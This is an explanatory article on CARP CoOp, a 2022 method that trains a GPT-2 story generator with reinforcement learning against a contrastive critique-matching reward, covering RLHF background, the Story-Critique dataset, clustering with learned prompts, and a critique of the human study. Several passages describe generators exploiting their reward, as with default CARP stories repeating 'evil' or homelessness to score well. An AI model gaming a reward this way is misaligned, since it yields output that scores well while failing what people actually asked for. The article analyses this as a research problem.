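# CARP CoOp: contrastive reward models for storytelling preferences

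## Background: learned rewards for story generators, and the CARP model

CARP CoOp is a method for training a language model to write short stories with a quality the user chooses, such as sadness, rich visual imagery, or a main character who is a good person. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Language models of the early 2020s wrote fluent passages but followed such requests inconsistently. In 2022, there were two common ways to get more control.

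The simpler way to steer a story was to state the preference in the prompt of a very large model, such as GPT-3 or the open GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion parameters). This worked consistently for some qualities but erratically for others, such as the protagonist's moral character. The alternative was to use a second model to adjust the large model's token probabilities during generation. In *GeDi*, for example, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model on labelled texts, such as positive and negative film reviews, and used it to favour tokens typical of the wanted label. This kind of steering generally needs labelled examples, although a GeDi model trained on four topics could also steer towards a new one from a keyword alone. Nobody had labelled examples for most of the qualities that readers notice in stories.

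Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) took a different approach in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*. They worked mainly at the AI lab CarperAI, the research group EleutherAI and Georgia Tech. Their reward came from CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing), a model that scores how well a written critique fits a story passage, which an overlapping group had published a year earlier. They chose a critique that expressed the quality they wanted, then trained a small 750-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write passages that scored highly against it. CARP's raw score proved an unreliable reward, and much of the 2022 paper describes how they fixed it by combining clustering with learned prompts. The "CoOp" in the name comes from the prompt technique, Context Optimization.

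### Rewards from human comparisons

Developers were already training generators against learned scores before 2022. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people which of several texts they prefer and use the answers to train a reward model, which gives any text a single score. They then train the generator to write texts that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the version that became the standard reference, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

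The fitting step rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices. It takes the probability that a person prefers text A to text B to be sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises, on average over the pairs,

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the two texts have equal scores, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen text scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero. The human choices used for training are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and reward models fitted to some labelers predicted the others' choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy.

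In the last step the generator's training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y the text written in reply, π the generator under training and π_ref the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the two models have drifted apart. In practice Ouyang and colleagues charged it token by token, as the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old, and used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for the training itself. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Some price is necessary because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a generator with no restraint will sooner or later reach texts that score well and read badly. The same loss and the same objective are still textbook material in the 2026 edition of Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although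 RLHF is by now one stage in a longer sequence of training methods.

This method is hard to apply to stories because it depends on comparisons. Comparing stories by sadness provides little information about their imagery, so each new quality would require collecting new comparisons. Castricato and colleagues instead used judgements that readers had already written for their own purposes.

### The Story-Critique dataset

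CARP provided those judgements. Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Cut the CARP*, built the model to evaluate stories, not to train other models. Automatic measures such as ROUGE were poor measures of story quality and easy to game, and better methods needed human readers every time, so the group wanted a scorer that could run inside an automatic pipeline. They found no existing dataset of stories with comments attached to particular passages, so they assembled one from stories that had never been formally published. The Story-Critique dataset has 1,378,696 passage-critique pairs from more than 80,000 stories, or roughly 17 per story.

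CARP is trained to match critiques to passages, and two features of raw critiques would make that task trivially easy. Critics quote the passage, and if a critique repeats eight words of it, a text search can find the match without any grasp of what the critic meant. Critics also name characters. If only one story in a batch has a heroine called Marguerite and only one critique complains about Marguerite, the name alone is enough to match them. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, which is when the training data contain a shortcut to the answer and the model learns it.

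To block the first shortcut, Matiana and colleagues found the longest sequence of words that each critique shared with its passage, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and replaced it with a quotation marker if it had four or more words. They rejected the easier method of searching for quotation marks because critics often quote without them and also use them for suggested rewrites. They chose the four-word threshold by experiment, and it leaves in place common phrases that appear in both texts by chance. To block the second shortcut, they used software that recognises names and works out which mentions refer to the same person, then substituted generic numbered names such as John0. A manual check of 200 replacements found no missed names. The substitution also protected the writers' privacy. They then dropped about 75,000 pairs in which the passage or critique had fewer than eight characters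 ("lol", "good") and cut every text to 512 tokens.

The remaining text is mostly editorial language. An automatic classifier rated 32 per cent of the critiques as positive, compared with 67 per cent of the reader responses in WritingPrompts, the closest comparable dataset. The negative critiques were also twice as long as the positive ones on average. The dataset therefore contains more detailed criticism than detailed praise, and what CARP learned from it presumably has the same imbalance.

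The data have never been public. The people who hosted the stories said that the writers did not want their full texts circulated or any story traced back to them, and that the hosts also wanted to remain anonymous. Matiana and colleagues therefore stored the passages without story identifiers, which makes it harder to reconstruct a story. An earlier version of their paper promised a public release of the anonymised pairs, but in a footnote to the later version they withdrew the promise and left the decision to the hosts, who control the dataset. A year later, Castricato and colleagues still called the dataset non-public "due to licensing issues despite best efforts", and acknowledged that this kept them from exploring the biases that CARP must have absorbed. EleutherAI put the training code in an open repository, so outsiders can repeat the procedure on their own critiques, but they cannot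 inspect the ones used to train CARP.

### Two encoders and a matching game

CARP copies the design of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. An encoder is a network that turns its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. CARP has two text encoders, one for passages and one for critiques. Both start from RoBERTa, a language model that reads a whole text at once and produces a vector for every token. CARP adds up the token vectors, normalises the sum and passes it through a final layer that outputs 2,048 numbers, scaled so that the vector has length one. The match between a passage and a critique is the cosine of the angle between their two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right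 angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Contrastive learning, the method behind both models, pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes all other combinations apart. CARP's training takes 2,048 pairs at a time. That gives about 4.2 million possible combinations of a passage with a critique, of which 2,048 are true. Write pᵢ for the vector of passage i, cⱼ for the vector of critique j, and s for a scale factor. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one, then gives the probability of picking the right critique for passage i:

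P(critique i | passage i) = exp(s · cos(pᵢ, cᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(pᵢ, cⱼ)).

The reverse task, picking the right passage for critique i, has the same numerator, but its denominator runs over passages:

P(passage i | critique i) = exp(s · cos(pᵢ, cᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(pⱼ, cᵢ)).

The symmetric contrastive loss gives equal weight to both:

L = ½ · average over i of [−log P(critique i | passage i) − log P(passage i | critique i)].

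Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passage has cosine 0.6 with its own critique and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others, and that the scale is 10. The scores are then 6, 2 and 1, and their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The true critique's probability is 403.4/413.5 = 0.976, so the loss for this row is −log 0.976 = 0.025. At a scale of 1, the same cosines would give the true critique a probability of only 0.44.

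The scale matters even more in a full batch. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so at a scale of 1 even a perfect model, with cosine 1 for the true critique and −1 for the other 2,047, could give the true one a probability of at most 0.4 per cent. CARP therefore learns the scale, which the paper calls a temperature, along with the rest of the network. Matiana and colleagues limited it to between ln(1/100) and ln(100) to keep training stable. If the parameter is a logarithm, as it is in CLIP, this allows multipliers from 0.01 to 100.

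They trained three sizes and tested them on 1,000 held-out pairs after 1,400 steps, which amounts to about two passes through the data.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARP-Tiny | 58 million | 5.06 | 14.2% |
| CARP-Base | 252 million | 4.76 | 14.8% |
| CARP-Large | 715 million | 4.51 | 17.6% |

If each passage had all 1,000 held-out critiques to choose from, guessing would score 0.1 per cent, so an accuracy of 17.6 per cent would be well above chance. Full accuracy is out of reach because a critique such as "Show, don't tell" suits many passages, but the loss counts it as correct only for the passage it was written about.

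### What the score measures

It is possible to work out what a perfectly trained model of this kind would compute. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, did so for the one-way version of the loss. Applied to CARP, their argument runs as follows. Of the critiques in a batch, one comes from the distribution of critiques for this passage, and the rest come from the distribution of critiques in general. The chance that critique i is the genuine one is then proportional to p(cᵢ | passage) multiplied by the general probabilities p(cⱼ) of all the others. Dividing by the product of all the general probabilities, which is the same for every candidate, leaves

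p(cᵢ | passage) / p(cᵢ).

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these chances, so the exponential of the ideal score is proportional to this ratio, which measures how much more likely the critique is for this passage than for passages in general. To use invented figures again, if "show, don't tell" appears under 2 per cent of all passages and 4 per cent of passages like this one, its ratio is 2. If a remark about a confusing dream sequence appears under 0.01 per cent of all passages and 0.5 per cent of passages like this one, its ratio is 50. The dream remark gets a much higher score, even though a critic is eight times as likely to write "show, don't tell" about this passage.

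*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) restates the corresponding result for the two-way loss that CARP uses: the best possible score is the logarithm of this ratio, known as pointwise mutual information, plus a constant. If the loss only involved picking critiques for a given passage, it would not change when every score for that passage rose by the same amount, so scores of different passages would not be comparable. The reverse task, picking passages for a given critique, makes them comparable, which a reward requires. For a fixed critique, p(c) is the same for all passages, so the ideal score ranks passages by how likely a critic would be to write that critique about them. Real models fall short of this ideal. Uesaka and colleagues note that training may stop at an imperfect solution, and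 that a cosine between two vectors may be too simple a function to reproduce the true ratios.

The score therefore measures how well a passage fits a critique, not how good the passage is. A clumsy passage about a funeral can match "this is really depressing" better than a well-written one that is only wistful. The score reflects quality only as far as critics' wording does, and it also reflects their habits. Matiana and colleagues noticed that a smiley works as a test for approval, because critics in the dataset added one when they liked a passage, and that an opening "..." works as a test for faulty wording. Castricato and colleagues call CARP a "general purpose preference model", a somewhat generous description because CARP was not trained on choices between two stories.

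### The 2021 evaluation

Matiana and colleagues tested whether CARP would pick the same critiques as human readers. They recruited 200 college-educated native English speakers through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and showed each of them three of seven stories, so about 86 people read each story. Every story came with the same nine short reviews, including "This kind of drags on" and "Could use more visual imagery". Readers could select more than one review and selected 3.2 on average. The researchers applied a softmax to the votes to get a distribution over the nine reviews for each story, then compared it with each model's distribution.

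The three rival models used GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion parameters. The first was fine-tuned on the Story-Critique pairs to write critiques. The other two were the original model with different prompts, one containing two sample passages and critiques and the other written as a multiple-choice quiz. Each model scored a review by how probable the review's text was, per byte, after the story.

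CARP's distributions were closer to the readers' than those of the prompted models, and they improved on average with size. CARP-Large is about one-eighth the size of GPT-J, yet its cosine similarity with the human distribution reached 0.9 on some stories. The fine-tuned GPT-J did worst of the three models compared with CARP, despite having trained on the same critiques. The ratio derived above suggests a possible reason, which the paper does not test: GPT-J scored each review by its plain probability, which favors stock phrases whatever the story, whereas a contrastive score discounts phrases that fit every story. When the fine-tuned model wrote critiques of seven sample passages, four proposed cutting something.

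The comparison was not quite even, though. For CARP, the researchers paraphrased each review four ways and averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of any particular wording. For GPT-J, they describe only one hand-written version of each review. The measure is also sensitive to the scale of the votes because a softmax exaggerates differences between large numbers. On raw vote counts, a lead of ten votes would give the top review about 22,000 times the weight of the next. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the votes.

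The larger weakness is that the test used only seven stories. Two hundred readers give a fairly good estimate of opinion on each story, but every claim about which model is better, or about improvement with size, rests on seven data points per model. All seven stories came from colleagues of the researchers and were short enough to fit CARP's 512 tokens. The test also only compared different reviews of the same story. A reward for a story generator has to compare different passages against the same critique, and those passages come from a model whose training pushes it towards whatever scores well.

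## How CARP CoOp turns critiques into a training reward

Castricato and colleagues first used CARP's raw score for a written critique as the reward, a version known as default CARP. With some critiques the generator learned nothing, and with others it ended up producing only one narrow kind of story. To fix this, they developed CARP CoOp, which replaces the score but keeps the rest of the training loop.

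### The training loop

The generator is GPT-2-large. The 2022 paper gives its size as 750 million parameters, though *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives 774 million for a GPT-2 model of this class. Castricato and colleagues first fine-tuned the generator on part of ROCStories, a corpus of 100,000 five-sentence stories about everyday events, so that it would reliably write stories. They held back 5 per cent of the corpus to supply story openings.

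Each training sample starts with the first five tokens of a held-back story. The generator continues until it ends the text or reaches 60 tokens. After the last token, CARP compares the continuation with the critique and returns a single number. The KL penalty applies at every token.

PPO uses that one number to adjust the model's token probabilities. It treats the story so far as the state and the next token as the action. An extra network output, the value head, predicts how much reward the finished passage will receive. If the passage does better than predicted, PPO raises the probabilities of its tokens, and if it does worse, PPO lowers them. A clipping range of 0.2 removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one update, which limits the effect of a single passage that scores well by chance.

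Each training run had 20,000 steps, with 64 records per step, and took about an hour on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Castricato and colleagues got the best results when they trained only the last two layers of the network.

The CARP CoOp paper uses TRL, an open library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Its appendix contains one sample configuration, for a CARP CoOp run aimed at "evil" stories. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a page of the TRL documentation, lists the default settings.

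| Setting | Sample configuration | TRL default |
|---|---|---|
| Initial KL coefficient | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KL target | 50 | 6 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.00001 |
| Steps | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Prompt length (tokens) | 14 | none |
| Longest continuation (tokens) | 60 | none |

The prompt length of 14 conflicts with the five tokens in the main text, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The code would show which length is correct, but EleutherAI's public CARP repository includes only the CoOp fine-tuning and lists preference learning as coming "soon". The last recorded change to the repository was in September 2022, a month before the paper came out, according to Ecosyste.ms' *magiCARP*, a record of the repository's history that runs to April 2023.

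The KL target matters more than the initial coefficient. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient could end up at very different distances from the original model, so for some experiments they adjusted the coefficient β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the generator has drifted by 20 nats (a nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural). If the target is 6, the drift is too large and β rises by 2 per cent at each update, but if the target is 50, the drift is too small and β falls by 2 per cent. TRL's version of this controller is on by default. If Castricato and colleagues left it on, 0.2 was only the starting value of β, the weight on the drift penalty, and β kept falling until the generator had drifted by 50 nats.

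Over 60 tokens, 50 nats is 0.83 per token, which means that the trained model gives each token it writes, on average, about 2.3 times the probability the original model would. At the default target of 6 nats, the factor is 1.1. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which used the same library to train for writing style, started from coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because larger values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The two limits are not strictly comparable, because drift adds up with text length. Castricato and colleagues also do not report how far their generators moved. Still, 50 is a loose limit for a reward that does not directly measure grammar or coherence. When Ziegler and colleagues trained for style, they relied on the KL penalty to keep the texts coherent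 and on topic.

### No learning and collapse

With default CARP as the reward, the generator sometimes learned nothing. At other times it exploited the reward and collapsed, overfitting to whatever CARP scored highly for the given critique.

The generator seems to have learned nothing in the paper's sample for "imagery". The default CARP story is about someone who takes seven days to sing three songs, and it has almost no visual detail. Castricato and colleagues do not describe what collapse looked like, but the stories in their appendix give an idea. Of the ten default CARP stories for a "good" main character, five mention homelessness. In one, a man gives a homeless man money and gum. In another, somebody takes a dog to a homeless shelter, and in a third, the homeless man dies. Kindness to a homeless person is a reasonable sign of good character, so CARP may well have scored such scenes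 highly. The generator seems to have learned to write about homelessness but to include the kindness only sometimes.

Three of the five "evil" stories use the word "evil" itself, including one about an evil clown and one in which a town banishes evil forever. Either story could match a critique containing "evil" by repeating the word, even without an evil main character. This is an inference from fifteen short stories, and the paper does not discuss the pattern.

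Castricato and colleagues blame the distribution of CARP's scores, which are continuous with "many middling values", making it hard for PPO to distinguish better continuations from worse ones. The difficulty varied with CARP's sensitivity to each critique, which is why some critiques had no effect and others had too much.

Later theory supports the claim about no learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reward variance is how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the texts that a generator is likely to write. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower limit on training time rises tenfold. This limit holds however accurately the reward model ranks the texts, so a generator would still learn slowly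 from a CARP score that put every continuation in the right order but kept them all between 0.31 and 0.34.

The theorem does not explain collapse. The loose KL target is at least as plausible a cause of collapse as the middling scores. However, the only published settings come from a CARP CoOp run, and the default runs may have used different ones.

### From critiques to labels

The fix is based on the idea that a reward should sort passages into distinct categories instead of placing them on a continuous scale. Castricato and colleagues had no labelled categories, so they looked for them in CARP's vectors using pseudo-labelling, in which a model assigns the categories without human annotators.

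The researchers ran a sample of the critiques through CARP's critique encoder and compressed the resulting vectors from 2,048 dimensions to two with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. In a search over settings, two dimensions had left the fewest critiques without a cluster. They then ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and marks isolated points as noise, on the compressed vectors. It found 91 clusters and marked half of the critiques as noise.

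The researchers then read several critiques from each cluster and captioned the cluster by hand. They dropped clusters with no clear theme and merged those with the same theme, such as two neighbouring clusters about humour. More than fifty captions remained. Some describe writing faults, such as "info-dump", "abrupt transition" and "confusing dialogue", but many refer to things in the story, including horses, trains, drinks and the solar system.

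Two dimensions are enough to find clusters but lose too much detail for scoring. Castricato and colleagues therefore computed a centroid for each promising cluster by averaging its critiques' original 2,048-dimensional vectors and rescaling the average to length one. Because CARP places passages and critiques in the same space, a centroid can classify either.

Assigning each critique to its nearest centroid causes errors, because a member of a large cluster can be closer to another cluster's centroid than to its own. To limit this, CARP CoOp discarded every passage-critique pair whose critique's similarity to the centroids fell below a threshold of twice the average cosine similarity in the dataset. Each remaining critique got the label of its closest centroid, and its passage got the same label.

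For Pseudo CARP CoOp, the researchers kept six labels: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. They used 1,000 examples of each because, with unequal numbers, the model overfitted to the common labels and gave weak signals for the rare ones. They chose these six because their clusters were far apart, so they call their results an "upper-bound" of sorts. They also expect that training on all 91 clusters would rarely do harm, since all are distinct enough. They give no figures to support this, and they had dropped some of the 91 as ambiguous and merged others as duplicates, which suggests that not all were distinct.

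The choice also shifted the reward toward subject matter, since five of the six labels are subjects and only imagery is a quality of the writing. The paper opens with a reader who wants a sad story, well-formed characters or a sophisticated plot twist. None of these is among the six labels, though "surprise/plot twist" was one of the captions.

### Learned prompts in place of written critiques

When labels replace critiques, CARP's critique encoder has no text to encode. Castricato and colleagues supplied the missing input with Context Optimization (CoOp), a method that Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* for the image-and-text model CLIP. To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the prompt whose vector is closest to the picture's. The wording can greatly affect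 accuracy. On one dataset, adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 per cent.

CoOp leaves the wording to gradient descent. Inside the text encoder, every token of a prompt is already a vector, so CoOp puts adjustable vectors where the words "a photo of a" would stand. In the form that CARP CoOp uses, the prompt for class i is

tᵢ = [V₁] … [V_{M/2}] [CLASSᵢ] [V_{M/2+1}] … [V_M],

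where all classes share the M vectors V and only the class token differs. If f is the vector of the picture, g the text encoder and s the scale factor of the contrastive model, then

P(class i | picture) = exp(s · cos(g(tᵢ), f)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(g(tⱼ), f)).

Training raises the probability of the correct class by changing the V vectors, while CLIP stays frozen. Two labelled pictures per class were enough on average to beat hand-written prompts, and with 16 the average gain was about 15 percentage points. The learned prompts are not readable. When Zhou and colleagues looked up the nearest dictionary entries for a prompt trained on food pictures, they found "enjoyed" among fragments such as "lc" and "beh". They also found that CoOp performed poorly when some training labels were wrong, which is a concern for using it with pseudo-labels.

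In CARP CoOp, the story passage replaces the picture, and the critique encoder reads the learned prompt. The original CoOp uses the ordinary word vector of the class name as the class token, but Castricato and colleagues train a new vector for each label. They call the resulting fully learned prompt a "soft-critique". It is less clear how much of CARP they trained along with the prompts. They report freezing its "embedding layers", which could leave the rest of the encoders free to change.

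The paper also describes the training target in two ways. In the main text, the target is a soft label, a softmax over the critique's similarities to the six centroids, and the model learns to reproduce it by minimising a KL divergence. (This divergence compares two sets of label probabilities and is separate from the KL penalty on the generator.) The stated reason for using a soft label is that many stories fit several critiques at once. In the appendix, the target is a hard label, the single closest centroid, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of that label.

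The difference could affect how strong the reward is. If a critique has a cosine of 0.6 to one centroid and 0.1 to each of the other five, a softmax over the unscaled cosines gives the closest label a probability of only 25 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The log-probabilities of the closest label and any other label then differ by 0.5, the same as the gap between their cosines, so the softmax separates the labels no further than the cosines already do. Multiplying the cosines by 10 first raises the closest label's probability to 97 per cent. Training on a hard label pushes that probability towards 100 per cent with or without scaling. Castricato and colleagues mention no scale factor for the soft labels.

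### The log-probability reward

During the generator's training, the user now picks a label, and the reward for a passage y is the log-probability that CARP CoOp assigns to it:

r(y) = log P(wanted label | y).

Suppose that default CARP gives two continuations the scores 0.31 and 0.34. The difference is 0.03. At a KL coefficient of 0.2, every nat of drift costs 0.2, so the better score pays for 0.03/0.2 = 0.15 nats. That is enough to make the better continuation about 1.16 times as likely, relative to the other one, as it was before training. Now suppose that CARP CoOp gives the wanted label a probability of 0.2 for one continuation and 0.8 for the other. The logarithms are −1.61 and −0.22, and the difference of 1.39 pays for 6.9 nats, or a factor of about 1,000. (All four scores are invented.)

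Much of this gain is a matter of scale. Multiplying the default scores by 46 or dividing the KL coefficient by 46 would open the same gap. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Razin and colleagues describe such normalisation as common practice. Castricato and colleagues do not mention it and did not test default CARP with rescaled scores, so their experiments cannot show how much of the improvement came from clusters and learned prompts and how much from larger scores.

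The label probabilities do have two properties that no rescaling would provide. The six probabilities sum to 1, so a passage that resembles all the labels equally gets only 1/6 for each. The reward also levels off. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 1.39, but raising it from 0.95 to 1 adds only 0.05, so a generator that already writes recognisable fight scenes gains little by making them more extreme. A raw cosine does not level off until the match is perfect.

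Competition between the labels also has a drawback, because the list has no "none of these" option. For a story about buying cheese, CARP CoOp must still divide the probability among family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting, and one of them may score high by chance. The filter made this worse by removing the training pairs that fit none of the six labels. CARP CoOp therefore never learned what such passages look like, although a generator trained on ROCStories writes many of them.

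The stories in the appendix look different after the repair. The CARP CoOp sample for imagery describes a tentacled creature in a putrid glow and includes the non-word "criseness". None of the ten "good" stories mentions homelessness, and none of the five "evil" ones contains the word "evil". Three of those five describe an assault or an armed robbery, but one is about a dog that refuses its toast. The stories about fighting are still narrow. In almost all of them, somebody throws a punch or swings a bat or an axe, although fighting leaves less room for variety than goodness does.

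### Good, neutral and evil characters

The second model, Alignment CARP CoOp, covers the protagonist's moral character. "Alignment" is a term from role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where players declare their characters good, neutral or evil. The critiques in Story-Critique do not address moral character, so there was no cluster to start from.

Castricato and colleagues built the examples from Moral Stories, a dataset of 12,000 short narratives. Each narrative has a situation, a moral action and an immoral action, and a consequence for each action. This gives two categories, but they wanted three, so they repeatedly drew a situation, an action and a consequence at random and gave them to GPT-J-6B with a few worked examples. GPT-J wrote a story segment and then classified its main character as good, neutral or evil. A softmax turned the model's scores for those three words into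 probabilities, which became the label. This produced 17,157 labelled stories. After removing uncertain cases, they again needed only about 1,000 per label.

The paper presents Alignment CARP CoOp as the case in which labelled preference data are available. But the labels came from GPT-J classifying its own stories, and the paper reports no human check of them. If GPT-J mislabelled unlucky characters as bad ones, Alignment CARP CoOp would have learned the same error and passed it on to the generator.

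### A fixed list of qualities

Default CARP is attractive because it accepts any sentence as a critique, though the resulting reward may be unreliable. CARP CoOp repairs the reward but gives up this flexibility, accepting only six topics in one version and three kinds of character in the other.

Later work on CoOp suggests that learned prompts do not generalize far beyond the classes they were trained on. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) split the classes of 11 image datasets into halves, trained prompts on one half with 16 pictures per class, and tested them on both halves. They compared CoOp with CLIP's hand-written prompts and with CoCoOp, their successor to CoOp, in which a small network adjusts the prompt to each picture.

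| Prompts | Accuracy on trained classes | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% |

CoOp's prompts scored highest on the classes they had trained on but lowest on the rest, where they trailed the hand-written prompts by 11 points. The comparison somewhat favors the hand-written prompts, because people had tuned them with all the classes in view. But the weakness is well established, and *MSGCoOp* (2025), a paper on a more recent prompt-learning method, still describes CoOp's fixed prompts as limited on new classes.

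CARP CoOp is more restricted than CoOp, which lets a user put the name of a new class between the shared vectors and accept a worse result. In CARP CoOp the class token is also learned in training, so a new quality has no token until somebody collects examples and trains one. Castricato and colleagues say in their introduction that "a couple hundred" examples are needed, but they used 1,000 per label for both of their models.

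## The human study: design, results and limits

Castricato and colleagues tested CARP CoOp with a matching task. They showed readers short machine-written stories and asked which quality from a list best described each one. A system did well if readers picked the quality that the researchers had trained or prompted it to produce.

### Four systems and 25 readers

The human study compared CARP CoOp with three other systems. The first, default CARP, used the same small GPT-2 and training loop as CARP CoOp, but with CARP's raw score as the reward. The second, GPT-NeoX-20B, had no extra training and was only given a prompt with the desired quality and an opening sentence. The third was GPT-2 steered by GeDi.

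GeDi works on one token at a time. A small language model computes how probable each candidate token would be in a text that has the wanted quality and in a text that lacks it, and Bayes' rule turns the two figures into a probability that the text has the quality. Krause and colleagues use this probability to adjust the main model's probability for the token. Suppose the wanted quality is being about fighting, "punched" is four times as likely in a text about fighting as in other texts, and the story so far gives no hint either way. Once "punched" is added, the probability that the story is about fighting is 4/5, so GeDi favours the word.

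Readers chose among six topics (family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting) or, for the protagonist's moral character, among good, neutral and evil. The researchers kept the two lists separate because stories about good characters often centre on family and stories about bad characters often involve accidents. With a single list, a reader could have picked "family" for a story meant to show a good character, and that sensible answer would have counted as an error.

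Four systems and nine labels make 36 generators, if each NeoX prompt counts as one. The generators produced 20 segments each, 720 in total. The researchers recruited 25 people through Prolific, and each read 44 segments drawn at random, which gives 1,100 readings. The task took 18 minutes on average, about 25 seconds per segment, and paid $12 an hour. In their 2021 evaluation of CARP, Matiana and colleagues had eight times as many participants and rejected the 2 per cent who failed an attention check. The 2022 paper mentions no screening or attention check.

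### Results

The table gives the share of readings in which the reader picked the intended label. The guessing column is one divided by the number of labels.

| Test | Guessing | GeDi | GPT-NeoX-20B | Default CARP | CARP CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.167 | 0.371 | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.615 |
| Moral character | 0.333 | 0.561 | 0.460 | 0.506 | 0.675 |

CARP CoOp came first in both tests. GeDi came last on topics but second on moral character, where the researchers had trained it on labelled examples. NeoX scored 0.460 on moral character, not far above guessing.

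The results for single labels appear only in charts. CARP CoOp led on every topic except religion, where NeoX's stories were easier to recognise. GeDi did reasonably well on some topics its training had not covered and badly on others, particularly stories with a lot of action. On moral character, CARP CoOp matched or beat NeoX for all three labels, while default CARP beat NeoX only for "good".

The topic chart also includes romance and horror, for which CARP CoOp had no labels. The description of the study doesn't mention these two topics, and it is unclear whether they count towards the other systems' averages. If they do, the topic row compares averages over different lists of topics.

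Castricato and colleagues report an average agreement between readers of 0.74. Agreement was about 0.77 for every system except GeDi (0.62) and about 0.75 for every label except imagery (0.58). They suspect that GeDi's low figure comes from topics outside its training, and that imagery is harder to judge. The paper does not define its measure of agreement. If it is the share of cases in which two readers gave the same answer, then readers agreed with each other more often than with the intended label. That would mean many of the "wrong" answers were reasonable readings of stories that had missed their target. For example, one default CARP story written for "fighting" is about a narrator hit by a car, and two careful readers could well both choose "accidents".

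### Recognition and preference

The paper's abstract describes CARP CoOp's generator as "preferred over a LLM 20x as large", and the results section uses "preferred" in the same way. But participants only chose labels, and never compared two stories or rated how good or enjoyable a story was. They recognised the intended quality more often in CARP CoOp's stories than in NeoX's, but the study did not measure which stories were better written.

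The stories about fighting show that a better-written story can be harder to label. One CARP CoOp story begins "And so, the angel punched me in the face" and continues with a slap, a kick and a block. It makes little sense, but almost anyone would label it fighting. In one of NeoX's stories, the narrator faces a pale opponent in an arena whose shield is on the ground and whose spear has lost its point. This story is better written, but a reader might reasonably choose "imagery", which was also on the list. In another NeoX story, two men talk over a beer about their time in the Marine Corps, and the text breaks off before anybody fights.

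CARP CoOp's stories are also repetitive. Somebody gets punched in five of its eight published "fighting" stories, three times in the face or nose. The study could hardly have detected this, because a participant who read 44 segments from 36 generators saw only about one from each. A generator that continued every opening with the same punch could have scored close to 1. Reward training tends to narrow what a generator writes, so a test of recognition alone misses the method's most likely drawback.

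### How certain the differences are

The paper gives no margins of error, but the design allows a rough estimate. If the 1,100 readings were spread evenly, each system had about 183 on topics and 92 on moral character. For two systems with scores p₁ and p₂ and n readings each, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

The following figures come from this formula and are not in the paper.

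| CARP CoOp's lead over | Topics | Standard error | Moral character | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default CARP | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| GeDi | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a lead of less than two standard errors could easily be chance. CARP CoOp's lead over NeoX is large enough in both tests, but its leads over default CARP on topics and over GeDi on moral character are not. The result against default CARP matters most, because that comparison is the paper's test of whether clustering and learned prompts repaired the reward. The estimate is compatible with either a large improvement on topics or none.

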